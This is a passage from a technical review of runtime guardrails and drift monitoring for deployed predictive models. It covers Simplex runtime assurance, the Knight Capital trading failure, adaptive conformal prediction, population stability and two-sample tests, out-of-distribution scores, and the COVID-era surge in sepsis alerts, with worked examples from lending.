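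*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) recommends a larger validation set and cautious confidence bounds to address the uncertainty of setting a threshold on few cases. A larger validation set would not solve the problem of shift, for which the paper recommends statistical tests that compare new inputs with old ones, followed by reweighting or adapting the model.

### Simplex and runtime assurance for aircraft

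Control engineers developed a guardrail that does not use the model's confidence at all. Lui Sha, a computer scientist, set out the idea in a well-known article in 2001, although *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) dates the design, called Simplex, to the 1990s. It lets an operator use a controller that nobody has been able to verify, such as a learned one. *A Container-based DoS Attack-Resilient Control Framework for Real-Time UAV Systems* (2018), which applies it to drones, describes how it works:

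1. Sensors send the same data to a complex controller and a safety controller.
2. The complex controller calculates a command designed for good performance.
3. The safety controller calculates its own command. It performs less well but is simple enough for engineers to test exhaustively and verify.
4. A decision module checks whether the system is within a set of safe conditions. If it is, the complex controller's command goes through.
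5. If the module detects a violation, it switches to the safety controller, which brings the system back to a safe state.

The module has to switch to the safety controller while that controller can still prevent an accident. Suppose a self-driving van is travelling at 20 metres per second, and its safety controller can only brake, at 5 metres per second squared. The van needs 20²/(2 × 5) = 40 metres to stop. But if the module checks only every tenth of a second, the complex controller could accelerate between checks. At 2 metres per second squared, the van would cover about 2 metres before the next check and then need 40.8 metres to stop. The module therefore has to switch when an obstacle is still about 43 metres away.

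With this design, engineers need to verify only the safety controller and the decision module. The complex controller can make serious errors, even with high confidence, without causing a crash. However, the design depends on accurate sensors and a reliable model of the vehicle. If the van needs 50 metres to stop because its brakes have worn, a 43-metre rule is unsafe. Simplex is also harder to apply to lending, where no calculation like a braking distance can immediately show that a loan is safe.

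In aviation, engineers call this approach runtime assurance. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of Auto GCAS, a system that prevents aircraft from flying into the ground. Its safety controller is a fixed manoeuvre that rolls the aircraft and pulls it up. The "complex controller" that it overrides can be a human pilot. Other designs adjust a dangerous command gradually instead of switching to another controller.

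Verifying the safety controller can be difficult, particularly if it also has to perform well. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) replaced that verification with checks while the system runs. The system always keeps a plan that has passed these checks, and uses it whenever a new plan fails them. They proved that the architecture is safe and demonstrated it with neural networks controlling groups of F-16 aircraft. The networks occasionally gave unsafe commands, but the checks prevented collisions. As with the original design, the safety proof depends on an accurate description of how the aircraft moves.

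### Knight Capital and pre-trade limits

Stockbrokers also need guardrails on automated systems, which can place thousands of orders before a person notices a problem. In November 2010, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted Rule 15c3-5, which requires brokers with direct access to markets to control the risks of that access. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how Knight Capital, a large US broker, lost more than $460 million after 45 minutes of unintended trading on August 1, 2012. Knight settled without admitting or denying most of the findings.

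Knight had written new code for SMARS, its system for splitting customers' orders into smaller ones and sending them to exchanges. The code was meant to replace Power Peg, an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. The new code reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician failed to copy the new code to one of eight servers, and nobody checked that all eight had it.

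When the market opened, orders with that setting activated Power Peg on the eighth server. Power Peg had originally counted the shares it bought or sold and stopped when it filled the customer's order. In 2005, Knight had moved the counting function elsewhere without retesting the program, so Power Peg no longer stopped. SMARS turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, about 1,500 a second. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and had sold another $3.15 billion short.

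Starting at about 8:01 a.m., an internal system sent Knight staff 97 emails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff didn't act on them before trading began at 9:30. After it began, staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the other seven servers, which activated Power Peg on those servers too.

The SEC found that Knight lacked several controls that Rule 15c3-5 required.

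| Requirement | What Knight had |
|---|---|
| Block orders that would take the firm past a capital limit set in advance | Limits for some trading groups, but no firm-wide limit that could stop orders automatically |
| Block erroneous or duplicate orders | Checks before orders reached SMARS, but no adequate check on the orders leaving it |
| Maintain procedures to manage the risks of market access | No written procedure for installing code on SMARS, for halting it when it behaved abnormally, or for deciding when to disconnect it |
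| Review the controls regularly | Reviews that didn't consider whether SMARS might malfunction |

The account where the unwanted shares first appeared had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could stop trading. If the positions built up evenly over the 45 minutes, they passed $2 million in about a second. Senior staff saw the positions growing on a monitoring screen, but the screen didn't show the limits, sent no automatic alerts and lagged when trading was heavy. Knight already used automatic shutdowns for certain strategies in one trading group.

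Knight agreed to pay $12 million in the first enforcement action under the rule (SEC press release, 2013), much less than the trading loss.

The cause was a software deployment fault, not drift. The customers' orders were ordinary, but SMARS processed them incorrectly. A drift detector on incoming orders would have found nothing, whereas a check that compared outgoing orders with incoming ones could have stopped the trading almost immediately. Later policy checks on AI agents also run between a system's decision and its execution. Supervisors now also ask banks that use AI about shut-off procedures, which were missing in this case.

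### Adaptive conformal prediction

A hard limit like Knight's $2 million stays the same until somebody changes it. In *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (2021), Gibbs and Candès proposed a way to adjust a model's margin of error automatically as the data change. Their method builds on conformal prediction, which uses a model's past errors to turn a single prediction into a range or a set of possible answers.

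Suppose the lender forecasts how many applications will arrive each working day. Tomorrow's forecast is 480, and 90% of past forecasts were within 60 of the actual number. Conformal prediction would give a range of 420 to 540. This range has about a 90% chance of containing the actual number if tomorrow is statistically interchangeable with the days used to calculate it. After drift, forecasts may miss by much more, making the range too narrow.

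The adaptive version changes the range after every outcome:

α_{t+1} = α_t + γ(α − err_t).

Here α is the target miss rate, and α_t is the rate used to set the range at time t. The term err_t is 1 for a miss, when the actual value fell outside the range, and 0 for a hit, when it fell inside. The step size, γ, controls how quickly the range adapts. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, a miss lowers α_t by 0.0045 and a hit raises it by 0.0005, so nine hits cancel one miss. After ten misses in a row, α_t would fall from 0.1 to 0.055, and the next range would be wide enough to cover 94.5% of past errors instead of 90%.

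If α_t falls below zero, the range becomes unlimited and cannot miss, which pushes α_t back up. Above one, the set is empty and must miss, which pushes it down. Because α_t can never move far outside 0 to 1, the hits and misses must eventually balance. Gibbs and Candès proved that after T predictions, the average miss rate differs from α by at most

(max(α_1, 1 − α_1) + γ) / (Tγ).

This holds however the data change, but the bound tightens slowly. If α_t starts at 0.1, the difference could be as much as 18 percentage points after 1,000 predictions and 1.8 points after 10,000, which would take about 40 years at one prediction per working day. A larger γ would tighten the bound but make the ranges swing more between too wide and too narrow.

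The guarantee also holds only on average, which is why *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes it as weaker than the usual conformal guarantee. A method could achieve 90% coverage by giving an unlimited range nine days out of ten and an empty one on the tenth, but it would be useless.

In practice the method did much better than the worst case allows. Gibbs and Candès used it to predict the volatility of stock prices, and measured coverage over moving two-year periods. They tested 12 stocks and showed results for four, chosen because ordinary conformal prediction clearly failed on them. The adaptive method's coverage stayed near 90% on these four, including for Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis, and the method also performed well on the other eight. They also predicted votes in about 3,000 US counties in the 2020 presidential election, ordered by time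 zone to imitate election night. The ordinary method's coverage dropped sharply when the results moved to a new time zone, while the adaptive method's coverage stayed at about 90%.

The results also depended on how they measured errors. For the stocks, they divided each error by the predicted volatility. Without this division, even the adaptive method's coverage swung widely.

If the prediction set for the lender's default model contains both "repay" and "default", the case can go to an underwriter, so the method works as a reject option that becomes more cautious after mistakes. But each update needs to know whether the last prediction was right. Gibbs and Candès designed the method for outcomes that arrive at every step, and they list delayed outcomes as an open problem. Because the lender's outcomes are delayed, its prediction sets would not adapt in the first year.

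### Newer monitors for learned systems

Simplex-style monitors for self-driving cars have mostly checked for immediate dangers, such as a collision or leaving the road. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) adds a check on whether the vehicle can still complete its mission. A turn might be safe in itself but leave the vehicle with too little budget to reach every required checkpoint. The monitor also checks that the route can avoid restricted areas.

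A perception model is harder to monitor because the system often has no independent way to check what is in an image. Lehmann and colleagues suggest using changes in the model's internal representation of an image instead of its confidence score. They cite TARDIS, a detector of this kind that one of them, Burak Ekim, had proposed with colleagues and tested on 17 types of shift in satellite data. But in Lehmann and colleagues' own measurements, corruption changed the internal representations of models pretrained on satellite or aerial images less than those of models pretrained on everyday photographs, even though the satellite and aerial models were more overconfident. Such a detector might therefore have the most difficulty detecting problems in the models that most need monitoring.

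*SHIFT-JEV* (2026), a method for decisions made by language models, combines a drift detector with a reject option. It estimates each answer's risk of being wrong and accepts the answer only if the risk is below a threshold. The method has two thresholds, one set using ordinary data and the other using artificially shifted data. The stricter of the two applies to every input after a drift alarm, and to any individual input that the system does not recognise.

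A threshold passes if the upper limit on the error rate among accepted answers, calculated with 90% confidence, is no higher than the error rate the operator tolerates. For example, if 4 of 200 accepted answers were wrong, the observed error rate would be 2% and the upper limit about 4%, so the threshold would pass if the operator tolerated 5% errors.

They deliberately left an input's distance from the reference data out of the risk estimate. In some of their tests, unfamiliar inputs were easy to classify, while some knowledge questions resembled ordinary inputs but received confident wrong answers. Switching to a stricter threshold avoids treating every unfamiliar input as an error, but familiar-looking questions could remain subject to the ordinary threshold if they never trigger an alarm. The 90% confidence also applies only to data like those used to set the thresholds, so a new kind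 of shift could still produce more errors than the operator allowed.

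## Comparing new inputs with old ones, from the 1990s to 2020

The lender has to wait a year to learn who defaulted, but it can examine this month's applications immediately. According to *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023), banks compare current applicants with those used to build a model, which lets them validate it to some extent before outcomes arrive. These comparisons need no labels, but they can't detect concept drift that leaves the inputs unchanged.

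### The population stability index

The most common comparison in credit scoring is the population stability index, or PSI. Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues (2023), in *The Population Resemblance Statistic*, trace the name to a 1994 book by E. M. Lewis. An analyst sorts applicants into bins, by income or by the model's score, and calculates

PSI = Σ (a_i − e_i) ln(a_i / e_i),

where e_i is the share of the reference sample in bin i and a_i is the share of the new sample. The difference and the logarithm always have the same sign, so no term is negative and a rise in one bin can't cancel a fall in another.

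| Bin | Reference sample | New sample | Contribution to PSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 50% | 40% | 0.022 |
| Medium risk | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| High risk | 20% | 30% | 0.041 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.063 |

Lewis proposed taking no action below 0.10, investigating between 0.10 and 0.25, and considering a new model above 0.25. At 0.063 the lender would take no action, although it now has 50% more high-risk applicants. If the three bins default at rates of 1%, 3% and 10%, expected defaults per 10,000 applicants rise from 340 to 430. The lender would also take no action on the broken credit-bureau feed, which cuts the recorded share of applicants with a missed payment from 11.6% to 5.8% but gives an index of only 0.044.

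The thresholds also stay the same regardless of the number of cases. Yurdakul (2018), in *Statistical Properties of Population Stability Index*, pointed out that banks were using them without reference to error rates, and set out to provide the missing statistical theory. Potgieter and colleagues give the resulting rule for two samples of n cases each, sorted into B bins. If the population has not changed, the index approximately follows the distribution of 2/n times a chi-square variable with B − 1 degrees of freedom. This variable averages B − 1, so chance alone produces an average index of about 2(B − 1)/n.

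| Cases in each sample | Bins | Average PSI with no change | Level that chance exceeds 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3 | 0.0004 | 0.0012 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 0.0018 | 0.0034 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.018 | 0.034 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.18 | 0.34 |

With 10,000 cases in each sample, the "stable" 0.063 is more than 50 times the level that chance alone would rarely exceed. With 100 cases in each sample and ten bins, the index averages 0.18 even when the population has not changed, which is high enough to warrant an investigation under Lewis's rule. By the same approximation, it would exceed 0.10 about 83% of the time and 0.25 about 19% of the time.

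A very large reference sample halves this noise, because only the new sample then varies much. Potgieter and colleagues simulated this with ten equal bins. With 50 new cases and no change, the index reached 0.25 in 24% of simulations, and with 200 it practically never did. When they simulated a real change with a true index of 0.1 and 500 cases, only 0.03% of the results reached 0.25. They count this as a failure to detect a moderate shift, which seems a little harsh, since Lewis's rule requires only an investigation at 0.1.

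Their alternative, the population resemblance statistic, is Σ (a_i − e_i)²/e_i. Its thresholds depend on the sample size and on how large a shift the bank tolerates. They compared it with the PSI on anonymised portfolios from a large South African financial company, using green for no action, amber for closer monitoring and red for rebuilding the model.

| Borrowers per bin | PSI | Lewis's thresholds | Chi-square thresholds | Resemblance statistic |
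|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 9, 12, 13 and 14, where 10 each were expected | 0.310 | Red | Green | Amber |
| 160 to 260 in ten bins, where 200 each were expected | 0.025 | Green | Red | Red |
| 440 to 572 in twenty bins, where 500 each were expected | 0.0045 | Green | Green | Red |

The small portfolio's index of 0.310 counts as green because the chi-square thresholds were calculated as if the reference sample were no larger than the new one. If the bank had a large reference sample, the 1% threshold would be about 0.27 and the same index would count as red.

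The last row shows a weakness in the new statistic. The recommended tolerance shrinks as the sample grows, and with 10,000 borrowers in twenty bins it is about 15 borrowers in a bin of 500. A bank that doesn't care about a 3% change in the size of a bin would still get alarms, unless it set the tolerance itself. In general, fixed thresholds are hard to justify statistically, but large samples make significance tests react to trivial differences, as du Pisanie and colleagues point out. The lender therefore needs to know both how large a change is and whether chance could explain it.

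Empty bins cause a separate problem, because the logarithm of zero is undefined. The formula that Potgieter and colleagues use skips any bin with no new cases. If everyone in the high-risk bin disappears and the rest keep their proportions, 50/30/20% becomes 62.5/37.5/0%, and the index is only 0.045, although the empty bin used to hold a fifth of the population. Adding a small number to every bin avoids skipping any, but the result then depends on the number the analyst chooses.

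A high index also doesn't show why the data changed. Du Pisanie and colleagues describe a model that treats more than two recent credit enquiries as a sign of risk. If a new credit provider enters the market and checks everyone for marketing, each person gains an enquiry and looks riskier, although nobody's finances have changed. Monitoring only the average predicted risk can also miss changes, because one input may raise the average while another lowers it.

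### The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test

The PSI misses changes inside a bin, such as incomes falling from the top to the bottom of the same bracket. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which dates from the 1930s, needs no bins. For every value x, it compares the share of old cases at or below x with the share of new cases at or below x, and its statistic is the largest gap:

D = max over x of |F_old(x) − F_new(x)|.

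Suppose 30% of applicants used to earn less than €2,000 a month and 33% do now, and this 3-point gap is the largest at any income level. With n cases in each sample, the usual threshold for a 5% false-alarm rate is about 1.36 × √(2/n). This is 1.9 percentage points for 10,000 cases, so the test detects the change, but 19 points for 100 cases, so the test misses it.

The test can easily miss changes that affect few records. If a fault corrupts 1% of incomes, the gap between the true distributions can't exceed one percentage point, even if the corrupted values are in the billions. For inputs with only a few possible values, the correct threshold also depends on how common each value is. In large samples, the test reacts to very small differences. It gave a red result in all six of Potgieter and colleagues' comparisons of 10,000 borrowers, including one with a PSI of 0.0025.

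Its main weakness is that it examines one input at a time, so it can miss changes in how inputs are related. Suppose that in both the reference sample and the new one, half of applicants have high incomes and half have large debts. In the reference sample, the people with large debts have high incomes, but in the new sample they have low incomes. Neither input's distribution has changed, so the statistic is near zero for both, but the new applicants are probably much riskier.

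### Maximum mean discrepancy

Comparing whole records instead of separate inputs can reveal this kind of change. Arthur Gretton and colleagues developed a test for this purpose and set it out in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test* (2012). It uses a kernel, a function k that measures how similar two records are. The common Gaussian kernel gives 1 for identical records and falls towards 0 as they get further apart. In the notation of *A fast and effective kernel two-sample test for large-scale data* (2021), the squared maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, is

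MMD² = E[k(X, X′)] − 2E[k(X, Y)] + E[k(Y, Y′)],

where X and X′ are two old records, Y and Y′ are two new ones (here Y does not stand for an outcome), and E means the average. If old and new records come from the same distribution, an old record is as similar to a new one as to another old one, and the terms cancel. Suppose the average similarity is 0.40 among old records, 0.42 among new ones and 0.39 between the groups. MMD² is then 0.40 − 0.78 + 0.42 = 0.04.

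To test whether chance could produce 0.04, an analyst can pool all the records, split them at random into two groups and recalculate, repeating this many times. If only 1% of these splits give 0.04 or more, the p-value is 0.01. In practice the averages leave out each record's similarity with itself, because including it would bias the estimate. *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests* (2026) still gives this version as the standard unbiased estimate.

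With a suitable kernel, including the Gaussian, MMD is zero only if the two distributions are identical. *Boosting the Power of Kernel Two-Sample Tests* (2023) states that the test will therefore detect any fixed difference if the samples are large enough. How large they must be depends heavily on the kernel's bandwidth, the distance over which similarity fades. If the bandwidth is too small, all distinct records look completely different, and if it is too large, they all look the same. A common rule sets it to the median distance between records. But when only one of 50 inputs changes, the other 49 still contribute most of the distance and can hide the change.

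The calculation is also slow for large samples because it compares every pair of records. Two samples of 10,000 contain about 200 million pairs. *B-tests* (2013) describes a much faster estimate that takes a running average over separate pairs. This estimate is worse at detecting differences, so the paper proposes a compromise that compares records only within blocks.

### The classifier two-sample test

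Instead of choosing a measure of similarity, an analyst can train a second model to tell old records from new ones. Jerome Friedman introduced this approach in 2003, and Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, analysed it in detail:

1. Label every old record 0 and every new record 1, with equal numbers of each.
2. Shuffle the records and split them into a training set and a test set.
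3. Train a classifier on the training set to predict the label.
4. Measure its accuracy on the test set.
5. Calculate how likely that accuracy would be if the classifier were guessing.

If nothing has changed, the classifier's accuracy on n test records is about 50%, with a standard deviation of 1/(2√n). For 1,000 test records this is 1.6 percentage points, so accuracy would exceed 52.6% by chance about 5% of the time, causing a false alarm. Lopez-Paz and Oquab also give a formula for the chance of detecting a change. At the same false-alarm rate, a classifier whose true accuracy is 53% would trigger an alarm about 60% of the time with 1,000 test records and 98% of the time with 4,000.

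The analyst can also look at which inputs the classifier relies on. If the classifier separates this month's applications from last year's using only the missed-payment field, an engineer knows to check the credit-bureau feed.

In one experiment, Lopez-Paz and Oquab compared conference papers on five pairs of topics, such as Bayesian methods and deep learning, with 138 to 394 test examples. A small neural network distinguished every pair in essentially every trial. The full MMD test succeeded in 88% to 100% of trials, and its fast version in 24% to 97%. A lender is usually looking for smaller differences than those between these topics.

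The test can miss any difference that its classifier fails to learn. A more flexible classifier can learn more, but it needs more training records, which leaves fewer for the test. Accuracy is also a poor measure of rare changes. If a fault corrupts 2% of new records in an obvious way, even a perfect classifier can only guess on the rest, so its accuracy will be 51%. *Two-Sample Test Based on Classification Probability* (2019) proposes using the classifier's predicted probabilities instead, which give more weight to the few records it is certain about.

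### Estimating label shift before labels arrive

These tests can detect a change in the inputs, but they can't estimate how many borrowers will default. Lipton and colleagues showed in 2018 that this number can be estimated from a model's predictions if the change is label shift, which leaves P(X|Y) unchanged. They called the method black-box shift estimation because it uses only the model's outputs.

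Suppose the lender's model flags every applicant with a missed payment. In the training period it flagged 50% of those who later defaulted and 10% of those who repaid. This month it flags 1,320 of 10,000 applicants, or 13.2%. If q is the share who will default,

0.132 = 0.5q + 0.1(1 − q),

which gives q = 0.08. The lender can expect 800 defaults instead of the usual 400, a year before the outcomes arrive.

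With more classes, the calculation becomes a set of linear equations, μ = Cw. The vector μ contains the share of new cases that receive each prediction, and C contains the share of old labelled cases with each combination of prediction and true class. The solution, w = C⁻¹μ, gives the ratio of each class's new frequency to its old one. In the lender's case, w is 2 for defaults and about 0.96 for repayments. The lender could weight past cases by these ratios and retrain its model.

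The model can be inaccurate or uncalibrated, but every class in the new data must also appear in the training data, and the predictions must differ enough between classes for the equations to have a unique solution. In the example, the number of flags varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 34. Dividing this by the difference between 50% and 10% gives an uncertainty of about 85 defaults. If the model flagged 12% of defaulters and 10% of repayers, the uncertainty would be about 1,500 defaults, making the estimate useless.

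A more serious limitation is that the method assumes label shift, which can't be confirmed from the input data. In the earlier covariate-shift case, the model would also flag 1,320 people, so the method would predict 800 defaults instead of the true 424. In the concept-drift case, it would predict 400 instead of 800.

Under the same assumptions, the distribution of outcomes has changed if and only if the distribution of predictions has changed. A lender can therefore detect label shift by comparing old and new predictions with a simple test such as Kolmogorov–Smirnov, no matter how many inputs the model has. In experiments with handwritten digits, Lipton and colleagues found that this method worked better than kernel tests on the images and nearly as well as a test that used the true labels.

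### Fifty tests every day

A team that monitors inputs separately has to run many tests. Suppose it tests 50 independent inputs every day, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm. The chance of at least one false alarm on a day when nothing has changed is

1 − 0.95⁵⁰ = 92%.

On average there are 2.5 false alarms a day, which would soon teach the team to ignore them.

The Bonferroni correction divides the acceptable false-alarm rate by the number of tests. To keep the daily rate at or below 5% when testing 50 inputs, a team would raise an alarm only when an input's p-value is below 0.05/50 = 0.001. This works whether or not the inputs are independent, but it is stricter than necessary when they tend to move together, as income and spending do.

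The correction makes real changes harder to detect. Under the usual normal approximation, an input must differ from its reference by 3.3 standard deviations instead of 2.0. To keep an 80% chance of detecting the same shift, the team needs about 2.2 times as many cases.

Dividing by 50 also controls only one day's false alarms. Over 30 days, the chance of at least one is still about 78% if the daily results are independent. To limit that chance to 5% for the whole month, the team would have to divide by 1,500. The daily results may not be independent, though, because every day's tests use the same reference sample. If that sample happens to contain unusually few young applicants, the age test may raise the same false alarm day after day.

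### "Failing Loudly"

By the late 2010s there were many ways to compare samples but little evidence about which ones worked for models with thousands of inputs. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, tested them on two standard image collections, MNIST, which contains handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, which contains small colour photographs. Their main experiments simulated several kinds of change:

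- random noise in the images
- rotation, movement and zoom
- adversarial changes, which are small alterations designed to fool a classifier
- removal of some or all images of one class
- combinations of missing classes and altered images

They varied the strength of the changes and applied them to 10%, 50% or all of the affected data. The tests used between 10 and 10,000 new images, a 5% significance level and five random splits of the data.

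Most methods first reduced each image to a few numbers and then tested those numbers. One applied a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, with the Bonferroni correction, to each of the ten class probabilities from an existing classifier. This extends the test of Lipton and colleagues from single predictions to full sets of probabilities. Another used an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses images, followed by an MMD test. The researchers limited the MMD tests to 1,000 images because of the computation required.

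| Method | Shifts detected with 10 images | With 100 | With 1,000 | With 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier's probabilities, separate tests | 19% | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| Original pixels, separate tests | 3% | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| Untrained autoencoder, MMD | 20% | 43% | 61% | Not tested |
| Original pixels, MMD | 14% | 28% | 55% | Not tested |
| Classifier two-sample test | 1% | 21% | 51% | 67% |

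The classifier's probabilities gave the best results overall, even for changes that were not label shift. Operators could therefore use the classifier they already had as a detector, without further training. The researchers were also surprised that many separate tests performed about as well as MMD, despite the heavy correction. The classifier two-sample test did badly with 100 images or fewer, probably because it had to use half of them for training.

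The averages combine very different results for different shifts. The winning method detected 54% of large shifts with 20 images, but needed 10,000 to detect the same share of small shifts. The mildest noise went undetected 90% of the time, even with 10,000 images. Changes that affected only a tenth of the data were also hard to detect.

Reducing the inputs to a few probabilities hides any change that leaves those probabilities the same. The researchers acknowledged this but thought such changes unlikely unless somebody designed them.

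The tests also found a difference that nobody had simulated, between MNIST's own training and test images. Researchers had treated the two sets as random samples of the same data, but the detectors raised an alarm (p = 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰). Many of the images that the classifier two-sample test picked out as most unusual were sixes. Sixes in the training set leaned slightly to the right, while those in the test set were more open and centred. The researchers who ran the tests judged the difference harmless to the model's accuracy.

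*Failing Loudly* remains a useful comparison of methods for images, but each of its tests examined one batch of data. The paper left monitoring over time, where one day's data resemble the next day's, to future work.

### False alarms under daily monitoring

In *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf* (July 2026), Singh studied repeated drift tests on the Adult Income dataset, which has about 30,000 usable records and 14 inputs such as age and occupation. Each simulated day, five detectors compared a random batch of 50 to 500 records with a fixed reference sample. He counted how many of 30 days had an alarm when nothing had changed, and repeated each experiment with five random seeds.

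The detectors were the PSI with ten bins and a threshold of 0.2, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, MMD, least-squares density difference (LSDD), and adversarial validation. LSDD is another kernel method that directly estimates the difference between two distributions. Adversarial validation is a classifier two-sample test that here raised an alarm when the AUC reached 0.6. The AUC is the probability that the classifier ranks a random new record above a random old one, so an AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

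To measure detection, Singh gradually raised the ages in the new data by a total of 5 to 20 years over ten days. The detection figures below are for batches of 200.

| Detector | False-alarm days in 30, 50 records a day | 200 records a day | 500 records a day | Drift days detected, age +5 years | Drift days detected, age +20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSI | 30.0 | 1.6 | 0.0 | 40% | 84% |
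| Kolmogorov–Smirnov | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 30% | 90% |
| LSDD | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 8% | 74% |
| MMD | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0% | 0% |
| Adversarial validation | 3.0 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0% | 46% |

The PSI raised a false alarm every day with 50 records a day and on 29 days out of 30 with 100. Under the chi-square approximation, 100 records a day should give only about seven false-alarm days if all 14 inputs have ten evenly filled bins and any one of them can trigger the alarm. Rare values that leave some bins almost empty may explain the difference. Like the PSI, adversarial validation has a fixed threshold and gave more false alarms with small batches. The other three detectors use p-values, which take the sample size into account, and they rarely gave false alarms at any batch size.

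Singh recommends Kolmogorov–Smirnov as a reliable default for small and medium batches. The test had the best balance of false alarms and detection in his experiment, but the experiment suited it. He changed only one numerical input, in one dataset, by shifting its whole distribution in one direction. This kind of change is easier to detect by testing each input separately than by comparing whole records. MMD compares whole records, so its failure to detect even a 20-year rise in age may reflect the experiment's design as well as the default kernel settings Singh mentions. A change in how inputs relate to one another could have reversed the ranking.

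The study's conclusion about the Bonferroni correction is less convincing. Singh reports that the correction substantially reduced false alarms at the expense of some detection. But his detailed results show identical false-alarm counts with and without it, for every test and batch size, and he gives detection rates only for the uncorrected tests. He also puts the corrected threshold for 14 inputs at about 0.007, whereas 0.05/14 is 0.0036. If the inputs are independent, 14 uncorrected tests a day should cause a false alarm on about half of all days, but the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test raised at most two in 150 days at any batch size. The tests reported as uncorrected may therefore already have included a correction.

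The daily batches were random draws from one dataset, so they also lacked the variation that weekends, paydays and holidays cause in loan applications. Detectors at a real lender would probably raise more alarms than reported here.

### Scoring single inputs

Detecting an out-of-distribution input is a different task because the system must judge each input on its own. Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel proposed a simple score for this in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016). Many classifiers end with a softmax function, which turns the network's raw scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The method treats an input as unfamiliar if the largest of these probabilities is below a threshold. They found that unfamiliar inputs tended to get lower values than correctly classified ones, though those values could still be high. *A Unified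 Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits their paper with coining the term "out-of-distribution detection" and describes the score as a baseline that was still not easy to beat.

*Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) introduced ODIN, which rescales a network's scores and slightly alters each input to widen the gap between the scores of familiar and unfamiliar images. With the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images, ODIN reduced the share of unfamiliar images accepted from 34.7% to 4.3%.

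Even a detector with those error rates would create a lot of work for the lender. If 20 of the 10,000 monthly applications were unlike the training data, it would stop about 19 of them, along with about 500 ordinary ones.

This kind of score also can't replace a two-sample test, because only the test can detect a rise in the number of ordinary-looking cases. But one application with a monthly income of €2 million would barely affect the test's result. Rabanser and colleagues say their tests can't determine whether an individual case is out of distribution, and suggest outlier detection may be more suitable when only a tenth of the data has changed.

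## What failed in use, 2020 to 2022

Most of the tests described so far used changes that researchers made. In early 2020, the COVID-19 pandemic changed the data reaching many deployed models within a few weeks. Patients, borrowers, clinicians and government policy all changed together, so it was hard to separate their effects.

### Sepsis alerts in the first wave

Sepsis, an extreme reaction to an infection, can damage organs and kill, but early treatment can save lives. Hundreds of US hospitals use the Epic Sepsis Model to detect it, which Epic Systems supplies with its electronic health records software. The model scores each patient from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes, and many hospitals alert staff when the score reaches 5 or 6.

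In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted alerts from November 2019 to April 2020, using a threshold of 6 and at most one alert per patient per day. They aligned the data by the week of each hospital's first COVID-19 case.

| Weeks since the first case | Patients in hospital | Alerts a day | Share of patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
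| −3 | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| 0 | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| 1 | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| 2 | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| 3 | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| 5 | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

Part of the rise came from dividing the alerts among fewer patients. Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the patients who stayed away were mostly healthier. But even if none of the 3,525 missing patients would have triggered an alert, 953 alerts among 6,634 patients would be 14%, not 21%. The other 410 alerts a day came either from sicker patients or from a model that was misjudging them. The study didn't measure accuracy, so it can't separate the two.

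A control chart of these figures would have raised an alarm in week 1 if it plotted the share of patients with an alert, but only in week 3 if it plotted the number of alerts. This takes the eight weeks before the first case as the reference sample, which puts the usual upper limits at 10.3% of patients and about 1,047 alerts a day. The share passed its limit first because the wards emptied before the alerts increased. A single hospital's figures would be noisier than this total, so its chart might well have taken longer to raise an alarm.

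Nurses at the University of Michigan were the first to notice a rise in alerts, which they reported had reached levels that "felt untenable", according to the university's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*. The hospital paused the alerts in April 2020, between three and four weeks after it admitted its first COVID-19 patient.

Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021) explain the decision in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, a letter to a medical journal. One of them, Karandeep Singh, chaired the hospital committee that made it. They call the alerts spurious and attribute them to a change in the mix of patients (data drift) and a weaker link between fever and bacterial sepsis (concept drift).

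This explanation is plausible, but the letter gives no accuracy figures to support it. The 24-hospital study, which Singh also co-wrote, adds that even accurate alerts can be disruptive when staff have no time to respond, and that many hospitals had designed their sepsis procedures around bacterial infections. Michigan could have had good reason to pause the alerts even if the model had remained as accurate as before. The records show that alerts rose and that people switched them off, but not how much less accurate the model became.

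The alerts later returned, although the letter says the committee decommissioned the model. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, report that Michigan used the original model for alerts until a newer version replaced it. Their Michigan data begin in November 2024.

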